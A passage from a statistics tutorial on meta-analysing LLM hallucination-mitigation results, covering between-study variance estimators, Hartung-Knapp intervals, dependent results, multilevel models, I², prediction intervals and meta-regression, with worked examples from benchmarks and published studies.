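The DerSimonian-Laird formula needs no repeated calculation, which made it the default in much software. In *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) identified 16 methods of estimating τ² and warn that DerSimonian-Laird can underestimate it, especially when the true variation is large.

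Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, looks for the value of τ² that makes the observed scatter most probable, after allowing for the fact that the mean came from the same data. The solution satisfies

τ² = Σwᵢ²[(yᵢ − pooled mean)² − sᵢ²] / Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ

with random-effects weights. The part in square brackets is each result's own rough estimate of τ², its squared distance from the mean minus its sampling variance. The formula averages these rough estimates, and the last term corrects for the fitted mean. Because the weights and the mean themselves depend on τ², the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing.

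For the five results, REML gives a τ² of 0.36, twice the DerSimonian-Laird value. DerSimonian and Laird's method measures scatter with the common-effect weights, so the very large prescription effect has little influence. REML weights the five results more equally. A third method, by Robert Paule and John Mandel, gives a τ² of 0.38.

Simulations mostly favour REML and Paule and Mandel's method over DerSimonian and Laird's. Veroniki and colleagues recommend Paule and Mandel's for outcomes with two values, such as hallucinated or not. Langan et al. (2018) prefer REML because Paule and Mandel's estimates tended to be too high when studies differed greatly in size, as benchmarks often do. REML is now also the default in RevMan, the software from Cochrane, which publishes the handbook.

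None of these methods can estimate τ² well from five results. The Q-profile, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 3.6. At the low end, retrieval's effect varies moderately between tasks. At the high end, retrieval would routinely cut the odds of hallucinating by a factor of ten on one task and multiply them by five on another.

### The Hartung-Knapp interval

The usual 95% interval is the pooled mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of the random-effects mean is 0.208 with the DerSimonian-Laird τ², so the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.40 to 0.92. It excludes 1, and the p-value is 0.02. But the formula assumes that τ² is known exactly.

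Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed a better interval, as did Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman independently. The first step is to calculate the scatter around the random-effects mean, with random-effects weights:

q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled mean)² / (k − 1)

If τ² is about right, q should be close to 1. The analyst multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This value is larger when there are few results, and for five results it is 2.78.

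In the example, q is 1.84, so the standard error rises from 0.208 to 0.282. The interval for the log odds ratio is −0.50 ± 2.78 × 0.282, or −1.28 to 0.29. For the odds ratio, that is 0.28 to 1.33, with a p-value of 0.15. From a baseline rate of 30%, the plausible average result now ranges from 11% to 36%. The conclusion therefore depends on the method:

| Estimate of τ² | Odds ratio | Normal interval | Hartung-Knapp interval |
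|---|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird, 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.92 | 0.28 to 1.33 |
| REML, 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 0.26 to 1.32 |

Doubling τ² makes the normal interval include 1 but hardly changes the Hartung-Knapp interval. When the estimate of τ² is too low, the ordinary standard error is too small, but q rises and offsets most of the shortfall. Van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, show that the method is equivalent to a weighted regression with no predictors, in which the overall scale of the variances is estimated from the data.

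*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) tests both intervals on thousands of simulated meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect. A correct method would declare 5% of them significant. With five trials of unequal size whose true effects varied, the DerSimonian-Laird method with a normal interval declared 8% to 15% significant, and Hartung-Knapp 5% to 10%. The paper also reanalyses 689 real medical meta-analyses. Of the 315 that were significant with DerSimonian-Laird, 79 were not significant with Hartung-Knapp. Only 14 were significant with Hartung-Knapp but not with DerSimonian-Laird.

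The five results on retrieval are like the harder simulations, since the largest variance is nine times the smallest. The Hartung-Knapp interval is therefore safer to report, though it may still be slightly too narrow. The best estimate is still a large reduction. Five results that differ this much can't rule out an average effect of zero, but that doesn't show that retrieval fails to help.

Hartung-Knapp intervals can also be too narrow when the results happen to agree closely, because q is then below 1 and shrinks the standard error. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) give an example with three studies of a gene variant and childhood arthritis in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*. The estimate of τ² was zero and q was 0.31, which cut the standard error almost in half. They recommend replacing q with 1 whenever it is smaller than 1, particularly when there are few studies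 with unequal standard errors. That change widened the interval in their example enough to include a zero effect.

With only two results, no method works well. The multiplier from the t-distribution is 12.71. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) found that Hartung-Knapp intervals are then usually too long to support any conclusion, while normal intervals miss the true mean too often. The paper also investigated Bayesian methods, which add outside information about how much effects plausibly vary. Medical researchers can get this information from thousands of earlier meta-analyses, but hallucination researchers have very few.

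The Hartung-Knapp interval can also cause problems when there are only three results. Deeks and colleagues describe three studies that all favoured a treatment but whose Hartung-Knapp interval included serious harm. They warn that relying on it could mean dismissing a treatment that works, and advise comparing the methods when there are only two or three studies. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend reporting conventional results alongside Hartung-Knapp more generally. For benchmarks, a sensible default is to use REML with the modified Hartung-Knapp interval and report the normal interval beside it.

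### What population do the benchmarks come from?

The random-effects interval estimates μ, the mean of a distribution of true effects. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, describe the studies in a meta-analysis as a sample from "a wider universe of potential studies". But researchers don't choose benchmarks at random. They use ones that are free, that referees expect, or that suit their method.

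An analyst could avoid the problem by asking only about the settings in the pool. Haghnejad and Farahati, following the statisticians Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea, call this conditional inference. If the five tasks are weighted equally, the mean log odds ratio is −0.57, with a standard error of 0.09 that reflects only the limited number of items. The odds ratio is 0.56, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.67. So retrieval clearly reduced hallucination on average across these five tasks, even though the Hartung-Knapp interval of 0.28 to 1.33 includes 1, which means no effect. The narrow interval applies only to these tasks and models, so someone who wants to know about others like them needs the wide one.

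The most defensible reading of "others like them" is the set of comparisons that would pass the eligibility rule if researchers kept choosing models and benchmarks as they do now. The mean of that population, μ, therefore partly reflects research habits. If four fifths of the results come from trivia because trivia is easy to grade, μ mostly describes the effect on trivia rather than the average effect on the questions that people ask chatbots.

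An analyst who wants the latter can estimate a mean for each type of task and then average those means with weights fixed in advance. A law firm might give legal questions 90% of the weight. This makes it much clearer what the average measures, but the mean for each type will be based on fewer results. This method also can't correct a bias that most of the comparisons share, such as the bias from weak baselines in research on contrastive decoding. As Deeks and colleagues point out, a random-effects mean is right only if the biases in the individual studies cancel out, which is unlikely.

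### Results that share a baseline or test items

The formulas so far also assume that the results are independent, but benchmark papers often report several comparisons with the same baseline. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong at baseline and 250 of 1,000 wrong with each of five retrieval prompts. Each comparison has a log odds ratio of −0.25 and a standard error of 0.10, if the runs are otherwise independent.

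The five comparisons share the baseline's variance, 1/300 + 1/700 = 0.0048. Each comparison's total variance is 0.0101, so the sampling errors of any two have a correlation of 0.47. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.045 for their mean. The correct figure is 0.076, because averaging the five prompts does not reduce the baseline's error.

Giving every run the same questions doesn't remove this correlation. Pairing the runs this way makes each difference more precise, as the previous section showed. But if all the runs are equally variable and equally correlated, pairing reduces the variance the comparisons share by the same factor as their total variance, so the correlation between comparisons stays at one half.

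The analyst can allow for a shared baseline by giving the software the covariances between results as well as their variances. Papers rarely report covariances, so the analyst often has to assume a correlation and check whether changing it affects the pooled result. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics, assumed a correlation of 0.7 between measurements on the same group of learners. When the assumed correlations were varied from 0 to 0.9, the pooled effect stayed between 0.516 and 0.536 standard deviations.

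Papers by different authors can also share sampling error if they use the same test items. If TruthfulQA's questions happen to suit retrieval unusually well, every paper that tests retrieval on them will get too favourable a result. Suppose 20 papers each have a standard error of 0.10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 because of the shared questions. The standard error of their mean is then 0.058, not the 0.022 it would be if the errors were independent. Adding a thousand more papers on the same questions would only reduce it to about 0.055. This problem is rare in medicine because a new trial usually recruits new patients.

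### Twenty results from two papers

Results from one paper tend to resemble one another even when they have separate baselines and items, probably because they share the same retrieval software, prompt style, grader and tuning effort. An analyst who ignores this can greatly overstate the precision of the pooled mean.

Suppose two papers each report ten log odds ratios, and every result has a standard error of 0.10. Paper A's results average −0.60 and Paper B's average −0.20. Within each paper, the results have a standard deviation of 0.14. The mean of all 20 is −0.40, but its standard error depends on how the analyst counts:

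| | Treated as 20 independent results | Treated as two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.055 | 0.20 |
| Odds ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Normal interval | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Hartung-Knapp interval | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 8.5 |

Treating the results as independent makes the standard error nearly four times too small. Hartung-Knapp doesn't help, because it also treats the 20 results as 20 independent pieces of evidence. The two-paper calculation uses only the averages, −0.60 and −0.20, and the standard error of their mean is half the difference between them, or 0.20. The last interval is far too wide to be useful, but it reflects a real difficulty, which is that two research groups got different answers and the pool contains almost no information about what a third would get.

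Ten more results from Paper A would make the problem worse. If all 30 counted equally, the mean would move to −0.47 only because one group had published a longer table.

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each paper and pool the averages. This works well for estimating an overall mean, provided the analyst calculates the standard error of each average correctly, but it discards the differences within papers. If a paper tests the same mitigation on a small model and a large one, the difference between the two results is some of the best evidence on whether model size matters. Keeping only one result from each paper also discards these differences, and it lets the analyst choose a convenient result.

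### Three-level models and crossed effects

A three-level model keeps every result and estimates how much papers differ. For result i in paper j:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

All the results in a paper share the term aⱼ, and each result has its own bᵢⱼ. The standard deviation of aⱼ is the between-paper τ, and that of bᵢⱼ is the within-paper τ. The first level of the model is sampling error, the second is differences within papers, and the third is differences between papers.

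For the 20 results above, REML gives a between-paper τ of 0.28 and a within-paper τ of 0.10. The standard error of the mean is 0.20, the same as when the analyst pools two averages. When papers report different numbers of results, the model also determines how much weight the extra results add. If results vary a lot between papers but very little within them, a paper with 30 results gets little more weight than a paper with three.

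Strohmaier and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of this model to 74 effects from 37 studies. They estimated τ at 0.42 between studies and 0.39 within them, so slightly more than half of the variance in true effects was between studies.

The three-level model assumes that each result belongs to one group, its paper. But Llama 3.1 8B appears in many papers, and so does TruthfulQA. If retrieval works unusually well with that model, results from otherwise unrelated papers will resemble each other. Statisticians call such groups crossed, because any model can occur with any benchmark in any paper. The analyst can give each its own term:

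effect = μ + paper + model + benchmark + result + sampling error

Suppose the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 between papers, 0.15 between models, 0.30 between benchmarks and 0.10 between individual results. The pool has 60 results with standard errors of 0.10, spread evenly over 12 papers, five models and three benchmarks. To get the variance of the mean, we divide each variance by the number of separate papers, models, benchmarks or results:

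0.20²/12 + 0.15²/5 + 0.30²/3 + 0.10²/60 + 0.10²/60 = 0.038

The standard error is 0.195, and the benchmarks account for nearly four fifths of the variance. Ten times as many papers, using the same five models and three benchmarks, would lower the standard error only to 0.187. Doubling the number of benchmarks to six, with no extra results, would lower it to 0.152. A paper on a new benchmark can therefore lower the standard error much more than another paper on TruthfulQA.

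If the question is only about these three benchmarks, the benchmark term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.09. This may be the more honest choice, since three benchmarks are too few to estimate how much benchmarks vary. The analyst can then estimate a separate mean for each one. (With the answers to individual questions, an analyst could add a term for each question as well, as a later section on other ways of combining benchmarks explains.)

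### Cluster-robust standard errors

A multilevel model gives correct standard errors only if it describes the dependence correctly, and a pool of benchmark results has many possible sources of dependence. Cluster-robust standard errors need fewer assumptions. The analyst divides the results into clusters, usually papers, and assumes only that results from different clusters are independent. Results within a cluster can depend on each other in any way.

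The method starts by adding up the weighted deviations from the mean within each paper, and only then squares them. With m papers, a common version is

variance = [m/(m − 1)] × Σⱼ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − pooled mean))² / (Σw)²

Independent deviations within a paper have different signs and mostly cancel when they are summed, before the sum is squared. If a whole paper is too favourable, its deviations add up and the variance grows. In the 20-result example with equal weights of 1, Paper A's ten deviations sum to −2 and Paper B's to +2. The squares of these two sums add up to 8, and dividing by 20² gives 0.02. The correction factor m/(m − 1) is 2, so the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is again 0.20.

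The method's main weakness is that it accounts for dependence only by comparing clusters, so it needs a fair number of them. With few papers, or with one paper that dominates the pool, uncorrected robust standard errors tend to be too small. The statisticians Elizabeth Tipton and James Pustejovsky developed corrections that adjust both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. If the adjusted degrees of freedom fall below about four, even the corrected p-values are unreliable. Even an analyst with 200 results should check the adjusted degrees of freedom, because those results may come from only six papers.

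Clustering by paper also doesn't account for dependence between papers that share models or benchmarks. If two papers copied a baseline from the same source, they should go in one cluster. If half the papers use TruthfulQA, merging them would leave too few clusters, so it is better to add a benchmark term to the model. The multilevel model and robust standard errors work well together because the model provides sensible weights and estimates the spread of effects, while the standard errors protect inference about the mean if some of the dependence within papers is modeled incorrectly.

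### A three-level meta-analysis of sentiment classifiers

In *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025) applied a three-level model to results from studies of software that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts, for example as positive or negative. They searched for papers from 2022 and narrowed 411 records to 20 studies, which reported 195 accuracy scores. One study supplied 39 scores and others as few as two.

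Some accuracies were close to 100%, where log odds become unstable, so Rohde and colleagues used the double arcsine transformation instead. They converted the pooled result back into a percentage, which gave a mean accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 85%.

About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% within them. Sampling error explained almost none of it, since Q was 518,042 and sampling error alone would have produced a Q of about 194. If the 195 scores had been independent, with the same total variance, the interval would have been roughly 78% to 82%. The model also kept the largest study from dominating, because with these variances a study with 39 scores gets only about 1.2 times the weight of a study with two. It would get nearly 20 times the weight if every score counted equally.

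Splitting the variance also helped the researchers show that the type of algorithm explained 23% of the variance within studies and none of the variance between them. Their model's coefficients, converted back to percentages, imply an accuracy of about 76% for simple methods such as logistic regression and 86% for neural networks. This comparison is fairly direct because most studies had tried several algorithms on the same posts. Adding the language of the posts and the number of sentiment categories explained about a third of the variance between studies, but the evidence on such features is much weaker because there were only 20 studies.

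Hallucination researchers can learn more from this study about how to handle dependent results than about how much their own results will vary. Rohde and colleagues pooled raw accuracy, not the difference between a method and its baseline. A study with easy posts, or one where nearly all the posts were positive, would have high scores whatever algorithm it used. They warn about this and note that 77% of the results lacked the table of right and wrong classifications needed to check for it. In a pool of mitigation effects, each model serves as its own baseline, so much of the difference in difficulty would cancel out, and the share of variance between papers could be considerably smaller than 71%.

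## Measuring and explaining heterogeneity

The sentiment study's Q of 518,042 shows that accuracy varied far more than chance would explain, but Q doesn't measure that variation in percentage points. Someone deciding whether to use a mitigation needs to know how much its effect varies, whether it sometimes does harm, and in which settings it works best. Meta-analyses usually report variation in the true effects, called heterogeneity, with I², although the prediction interval is more useful for most decisions.

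### I²

I² estimates the share of the observed variation between results that is not due to sampling error:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

The numerator is the amount by which Q exceeds k − 1, the average value it would have from chance alone. Analysts set I² to zero when the formula gives a negative number. For the five retrieval results in the previous section, Q is 34.8, so I² is 30.8/34.8, or 88%. Only about 12% of the variation between them comes from the limited number of test items.

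The same quantity can be written as

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance of a typical result. I² is therefore high when true effects vary a lot, but also when they vary little and the tests are very precise. *Basics of meta-analysis* (2017) gives the example of an I² of 50%, which is compatible with effects that range from 40 to 60 and with effects that range from 10 to 90.

I² can also look more certain than it is. In the retrieval example, the 95% confidence interval for τ² was 0.10 to 3.6, which corresponds to an I² between 81% and 99%. Over that interval, τ ranges from 0.32 to 1.9, a sixfold difference in how much retrieval's effect varies, yet most readers would call both I² values "high". Small pools are common in medicine too. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites three summaries of Cochrane's reviews, in which the median number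 of studies per meta-analysis was seven, six and three.

### The prediction interval

A confidence interval around the pooled mean covers the average effect, and it keeps narrowing as results accumulate. A prediction interval covers the true effect in a new, comparable setting, so it can't become narrower than the spread of the true effects themselves. The usual formula is

pooled mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

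where SE is the standard error of the pooled mean. For the five results, the mean log odds ratio is −0.50, τ² is 0.18 and the standard error is 0.208. The original version of the formula takes t from a distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 3.18 here. The interval is then −0.50 ± 3.18 × 0.474, or −2.01 to 1.01. For the odds ratio, that is 0.13 to 2.75.

If the baseline hallucination rate is 30%, retrieval could lower it to about 5% or raise it to about 54% on a new task. The five results are compatible with retrieval nearly eliminating hallucination on some tasks and making it much worse on others.

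*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cochrane now recommends k − 1 degrees of freedom. Using k − 1 narrows the interval to between 0.16 and 2.27. Replacing the DerSimonian-Laird τ² with the REML value widens it again, to between 0.09 and 3.7. All three intervals include both a large benefit and serious harm.

The ends of the interval are extreme cases, so Siemens and colleagues suggest also reporting how often a worthwhile benefit or harm can be expected. One of their examples is a review of whether care from the same midwives throughout pregnancy reduces caesarean births. The average risk ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.99, which suggests that it does on average. But they estimate that only 9.4% of comparable studies would have a risk ratio of 0.8 or lower, their threshold for a benefit that matters.

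By the same calculation, with odds ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 as the thresholds, retrieval would have a worthwhile benefit in about 70% of comparable settings, cause harm in about 10%, and make little difference in the remaining 20%. These figures are much easier to act on than an I² of 88%, but they depend on an estimate of τ from only five results and on the assumption that the true effects follow a normal distribution.

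Even a correctly calculated 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the true effects only on average across many meta-analyses. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated pools of five studies with large heterogeneity. With a parametric bootstrap, the method with the best average coverage, about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. With seven studies, the other methods, including the formula above, averaged only 80% to 90% coverage. Brini and Leung recommend prediction intervals mainly for pools of ten or more studies, and bootstrapping for smaller ones.

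### I² on large benchmarks

Suppose a mitigation's true log odds ratio varies between benchmarks with a τ of 0.1, and the error rate is about 30% in both runs. With n items in each run, the sampling variance of a log odds ratio is 2/(0.21n) if the runs are independent. I² then depends heavily on n:

| Items per run | Sampling variance | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0476 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 51% |
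| 5,000 | 0.0019 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.00095 | 91% |

The mitigation's effect varies by the same small amount in every row. If the mean odds ratio is 0.70, a τ of 0.1 puts 95% of the true odds ratios between 0.58 and 0.85. A baseline rate of 30% would then fall to between 20% and 27%, so nearly every user would benefit. Yet I² is higher at 10,000 items than for the five retrieval results, whose τ is more than four times as large.

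Accounting for pairing also changes I². If the two runs use the same 1,000 questions and their correlation is 0.5, the sampling variance halves and I² rises from 51% to 68%. Two analysts could report quite different I² values for the same results if only one accounted for pairing.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the problem in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated more precise versions of the trials with the same underlying variation. I² rose from 18.6% in the original data to 96.0% when the trials were 64 times as precise, while estimates of τ² moved between 0.008 and 0.028 with no consistent trend.

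Cochrane's handbook at the time described an I² of 75% to 100% as "considerable heterogeneity", and some reviewers refused to pool results with an I² above 50%. By either standard, almost any mitigation would look inconsistent on benchmarks with many thousands of items. Other researchers had proposed removing outlying trials until I² fell below a chosen level. Rücker and colleagues cite a reply by Julian Higgins, one of the inventors of I², who showed that the most efficient way to lower it can be to remove a large trial with a near-average result, which would discard some of the best evidence in the pool.

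### Dental examinations and software agents

A meta-analysis's confidence interval can be much narrower than its prediction interval. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 studies, most of which tested versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. I² was 91.5%. Mean accuracy was 63.7%, with a confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1% and a prediction interval from 29.7% to 91.7%.

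The prediction interval shows that a new test could easily produce a very low score or a very high one, although the narrow confidence interval might suggest that these models get about two thirds of dental questions right. GPT-4 scored 25.6% on 30 questions about prosthodontics (such as crowns and dentures) in one study and 93.8% on 16 general questions in another.

The reported I² and τ² imply that a typical test had about 90 questions. With ten times as many questions per test, I² would have been about 99%, but the prediction interval would have barely changed. Dashti and colleagues argue that high heterogeneity doesn't invalidate a pooled estimate if sensitivity analyses support it. They found that removing any one study changed the mean by no more than about two points. That is good evidence that the mean is stable, but the result of a new test could still be far from it.

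They also pooled results for each model separately. The Copilot group had an I² of only 25%, which they call limited heterogeneity, but its confidence interval ran from 14% to 100%. Their table of studies lists only two results under the name Copilot, 87% on 20 questions and 72.6% on 259, with others under its earlier name, Bing. If these two results made up the whole group, that would explain both the low I² and the wide interval. There was too little data to detect much heterogeneity, so the low I² doesn't show that Copilot performs consistently.

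Like the sentiment study, this one pooled raw accuracy. Pooled mitigation effects should usually vary less, although their I² could be just as high if the benchmarks were large.

Research on software agents provides a better test of what I² leaves out, because it pools effects that can be positive or negative. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, examined 64,380 attempts to fix real software problems. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each of which paired a language model with a framework, the software that supplies the model's tools and workflow. For each configuration, they measured how strongly a feature of the agent's behaviour was associated with success, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then treated the configurations as separate studies. For the three features below, 119 configurations had enough data:

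| Behaviour | Mean association with success | Positive | Negative | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating earlier patterns of action less | 0.263 | 113 | 3 | 90.3% |
| Spending a smaller share of actions exploring code | 0.018 | 61 | 44 | 89.4% |
| Making fewer errors | 0.006 | 47 | 48 | 69.4% |

The top two have almost the same I², but the association for repetition is positive in most configurations, while the one for exploration is positive in some and negative in others. If a typical configuration made 500 attempts and succeeded in half, both values of I² imply a τ of about 0.15. The true associations would then mostly lie between −0.05 and 0.57 for repetition and between −0.28 and 0.31 for exploration. These ranges are about equally wide, but their means are very different, and a prediction interval reflects the mean, unlike I².

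Of the three, the error rate has the most even split between positive and negative associations and the lowest I². Ma and colleagues call such a balanced split direct evidence that the same behaviour plays opposite roles in different configurations. That claim is a little too strong, because sampling error alone would also produce an even split if every true association were zero. An I² of 69% makes it unlikely that chance explains all of the variation, but some of the 95 signs are probably wrong.

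### Subgroup analysis and meta-regression

After finding that effects vary, an analyst looks for moderators, which are recorded features of the results that may explain the variation. A subgroup analysis divides the results into groups, such as trivia and summaries, pools each group, and tests whether the means differ. A common mistake is to check instead whether one group's effect is statistically significant and the other's isn't. Two groups with identical effects can differ in significance just because one has more data.

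Meta-regression does the same job for moderators of any kind by adding them to the random-effects model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the moderator's value for result i. If x is 1 for summaries and 0 for trivia, β₁ is the difference between the two mean log odds ratios. If x is a number, such as the size of the model, β₁ is the change in the log odds ratio for each additional unit. The term uᵢ now contains only the variation that the moderator doesn't explain, so its variance should be smaller. The share explained is

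R² = 1 − (remaining τ² / original τ²)

In the retrieval example, prescriptions, medicine and law are specialist subjects, while trivia and news are general ones. With subject type as a moderator, the odds ratio is 0.43 for specialist subjects and 0.97 for general ones. With the DerSimonian-Laird method, τ² falls from 0.18 to 0.09, so the moderator explains about half of the variation. The p-value for the difference is 0.01 with normal standard errors.

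This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are 15 ways to divide five results into two groups, and an analyst who has already seen the results can easily find one that seems to explain their differences. The Hartung-Knapp method also raises the p-value to 0.14. Retrieval may help more in specialist subjects, but this still needs testing.

Brini and Leung point out that a comparison between subgroups is observational even if every study in them was a randomised trial. The same is true of comparisons between benchmarks. A good paper changes only the mitigation between its two runs, but nobody assigns papers to benchmarks at random. Papers that use specialist benchmarks may also use different models, graders and retrieval software, any of which could explain a gap between subgroups.

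### How error types create heterogeneity

A mitigation can have different effects on two benchmarks even if it works in exactly the same way on both. Suppose it corrects 29.5% of semantic illusions, which the model can get right when someone rewords the question, and 3.9% of confabulations, which it never gets right. These are the average correction rates that Kim and colleagues found. If s is the share of errors that are semantic illusions, the share of all errors that the mitigation removes is

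0.295s + 0.039(1 − s)

| Semantic illusions / confabulations | Errors removed | Odds ratio at a 30% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 24% | 0.68 |
| 50% / 50% | 17% | 0.78 |
| 20% / 80% | 9% | 0.88 |

A mitigation appears more than two and a half times as effective on a benchmark with the first mixture as on one with the last. If half the benchmarks in a pool had the first mixture and half had the last, τ would be about 0.12. I² would be about 23% with 200 items per run and 94% with 10,000.

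The real gap in errors removed is probably smaller. The correction rates apply only to errors that the methods flagged, and the methods missed about a third of both types. Accounting for the missed errors lowers the shares removed to roughly 16% and 6%. The calculation also ignores correct answers that a method changes to wrong ones. But the ratio between the two benchmarks stays about the same, because it depends mainly on the difference between the correction rates.

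If papers reported the mix of error types, an analyst could use s as a moderator or pool each type separately. Few do, so the analyst may have to use the kind of benchmark as a rough substitute. For example, questions about obscure facts should produce more confabulations than questions about well-known ones, although the mix will also depend on the model.

Other ways of classifying errors may be more useful in particular fields. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations in an audit of answers about heart treatment. Of these, 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds and 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10.2% attributed a claim to a source that didn't support it. A mitigation that checks citations would have little effect there, but might do very well on a benchmark full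 of invented references.

The audit also shows how a judge's mistakes can create heterogeneity. Of the 606 errors the automated judge flagged, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the judge's mistakes. The rest reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. If a mitigation halved the true hallucinations and changed nothing else, the number of flagged errors would fall by only 23%. A benchmark with a better judge would show a larger effect for the same mitigation.

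### Model generation and abstention

Mitigations may also work differently on newer models. DoLa's gains, for example, were substantial on the first Llama models but mostly too small to detect on others. A pooled mean across several generations may not describe any model people now use. Release date is easy to record, but the baseline's error rate and the model's size are often closer to the likely cause of the difference.

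Abstention needs more care because it can be part of the test setting or a result of the mitigation. Whether both prompts allow the model to say "I don't know" is a reasonable moderator because the researchers decide it before the test. In the study by Kim and colleagues, inviting that answer left far fewer confabulations for a mitigation to correct.

The change in abstention rate between the two runs is an outcome. If a mitigation reduces hallucination by making the model decline more often, adjusting for this change will remove the effect the analyst wants to measure.

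### Too many moderators, too few papers

Error type, benchmark kind, baseline error rate, model generation and abstention are already five moderators. Brini and Leung cite a rule of thumb from Cochrane's handbook that a meta-regression should have at least ten studies per moderator, so these five would need about 50 studies, and 50 results from six papers would not be enough. In their chapter of the current handbook, Deeks and colleagues warn that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably. Testing five irrelevant moderators separately would also produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time, if the tests were independent.

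A moderator with many categories can seem to explain much of the variation by chance. Ma and colleagues had 43 frameworks among their 126 configurations. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still "explained" 33% of the variation on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of 20. The real labels explained between 34% and 64%, depending on the behaviour. For six of the 13 behaviours, they explained no more than shuffled labels plausibly could. Shuffling is easy, and hallucination researchers should do it whenever they use the model or the benchmark as a moderator.

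Two moderators that occur together may be impossible to separate. For example, older models tend to appear in papers that use older benchmarks. Suppose a pool has ten results from old models, nine of them on old benchmarks, and ten from new models, nine of them on new benchmarks. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for the effect of model age is 0.22 after adjusting for benchmark age. It would be 0.13 if the pool had five results for each combination of model age and benchmark age. The unbalanced pool would need about 56 results to match the precision of the balanced one with 20. If every old model were on an old benchmark and every new model on a new one, the two effects could not be separated with any number of results.

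Ma and colleagues ran separate regressions for frameworks and model families because they had too few configurations to include both. If some frameworks mostly use one family of models, the two regressions may attribute the same variation to different factors. To study how frameworks change agents' behaviour, they instead compared several frameworks running the same model, which avoids this problem. The equivalent for hallucination is a paper that tests one mitigation on old and new models with the same questions and grader, and a few such papers can be more informative than a large meta-regression.

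### The baseline error rate

A mitigation might help more when the model hallucinates a lot to begin with. Plotting each effect against its baseline rate to test this can show a relationship where none exists.

Suppose a mitigation does nothing, and the true hallucination rate is always 30%. In one test, the baseline run scores 35% by chance and the run with the mitigation scores 30%. The odds ratio is 0.80, so the mitigation appears to help when the baseline rate is high. In another test, the baseline run scores 25% by chance and the run with the mitigation again scores 30%. The odds ratio is now 1.29, so the mitigation appears to do harm when the baseline rate is low. Any error that raises the baseline rate on one axis of the plot also lowers the odds ratio on the other, and vice versa.

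If the runs are independent and the true effect is constant, the expected slope in an ordinary regression of the log odds ratio on the baseline's log odds is

−V₀ / (B + V₀)

where V₀ is the sampling variance of the baseline's log odds and B is the variance of the true baselines. With 200 items at a rate of about 30%, V₀ is 0.024. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, the slope is about −0.37. The mitigation would then appear to have an odds ratio 15% lower at a baseline of 40% than at 30%, although its effect is identical.

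The false slope almost disappears when the benchmarks are large or their baselines differ widely. It would be about −0.01 with 10,000 items, and about −0.02 with 200 items and a standard deviation of 1 between true baselines. Pairing also reduces it, because errors that the two runs share cancel out of the effect. The problem is therefore worst for small benchmarks with similar baselines, from which the analyst can learn least about the baseline's influence.

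To avoid bias from errors shared by the baseline and effect estimates, an analyst can fit a model that treats the true baseline and true effect as unknown and accounts for those errors. Alternatively, the analyst can take the baseline rate from a separate run of the same language model on different questions of the same kind.

A relationship that remains after these corrections may still depend on the choice of effect size, as with the search tool that corrects half of all errors on every benchmark. If the slope disappears when the analyst switches from odds ratios to risk ratios, a constant percentage reduction in errors is probably the simpler description.

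### When to report a pooled mean

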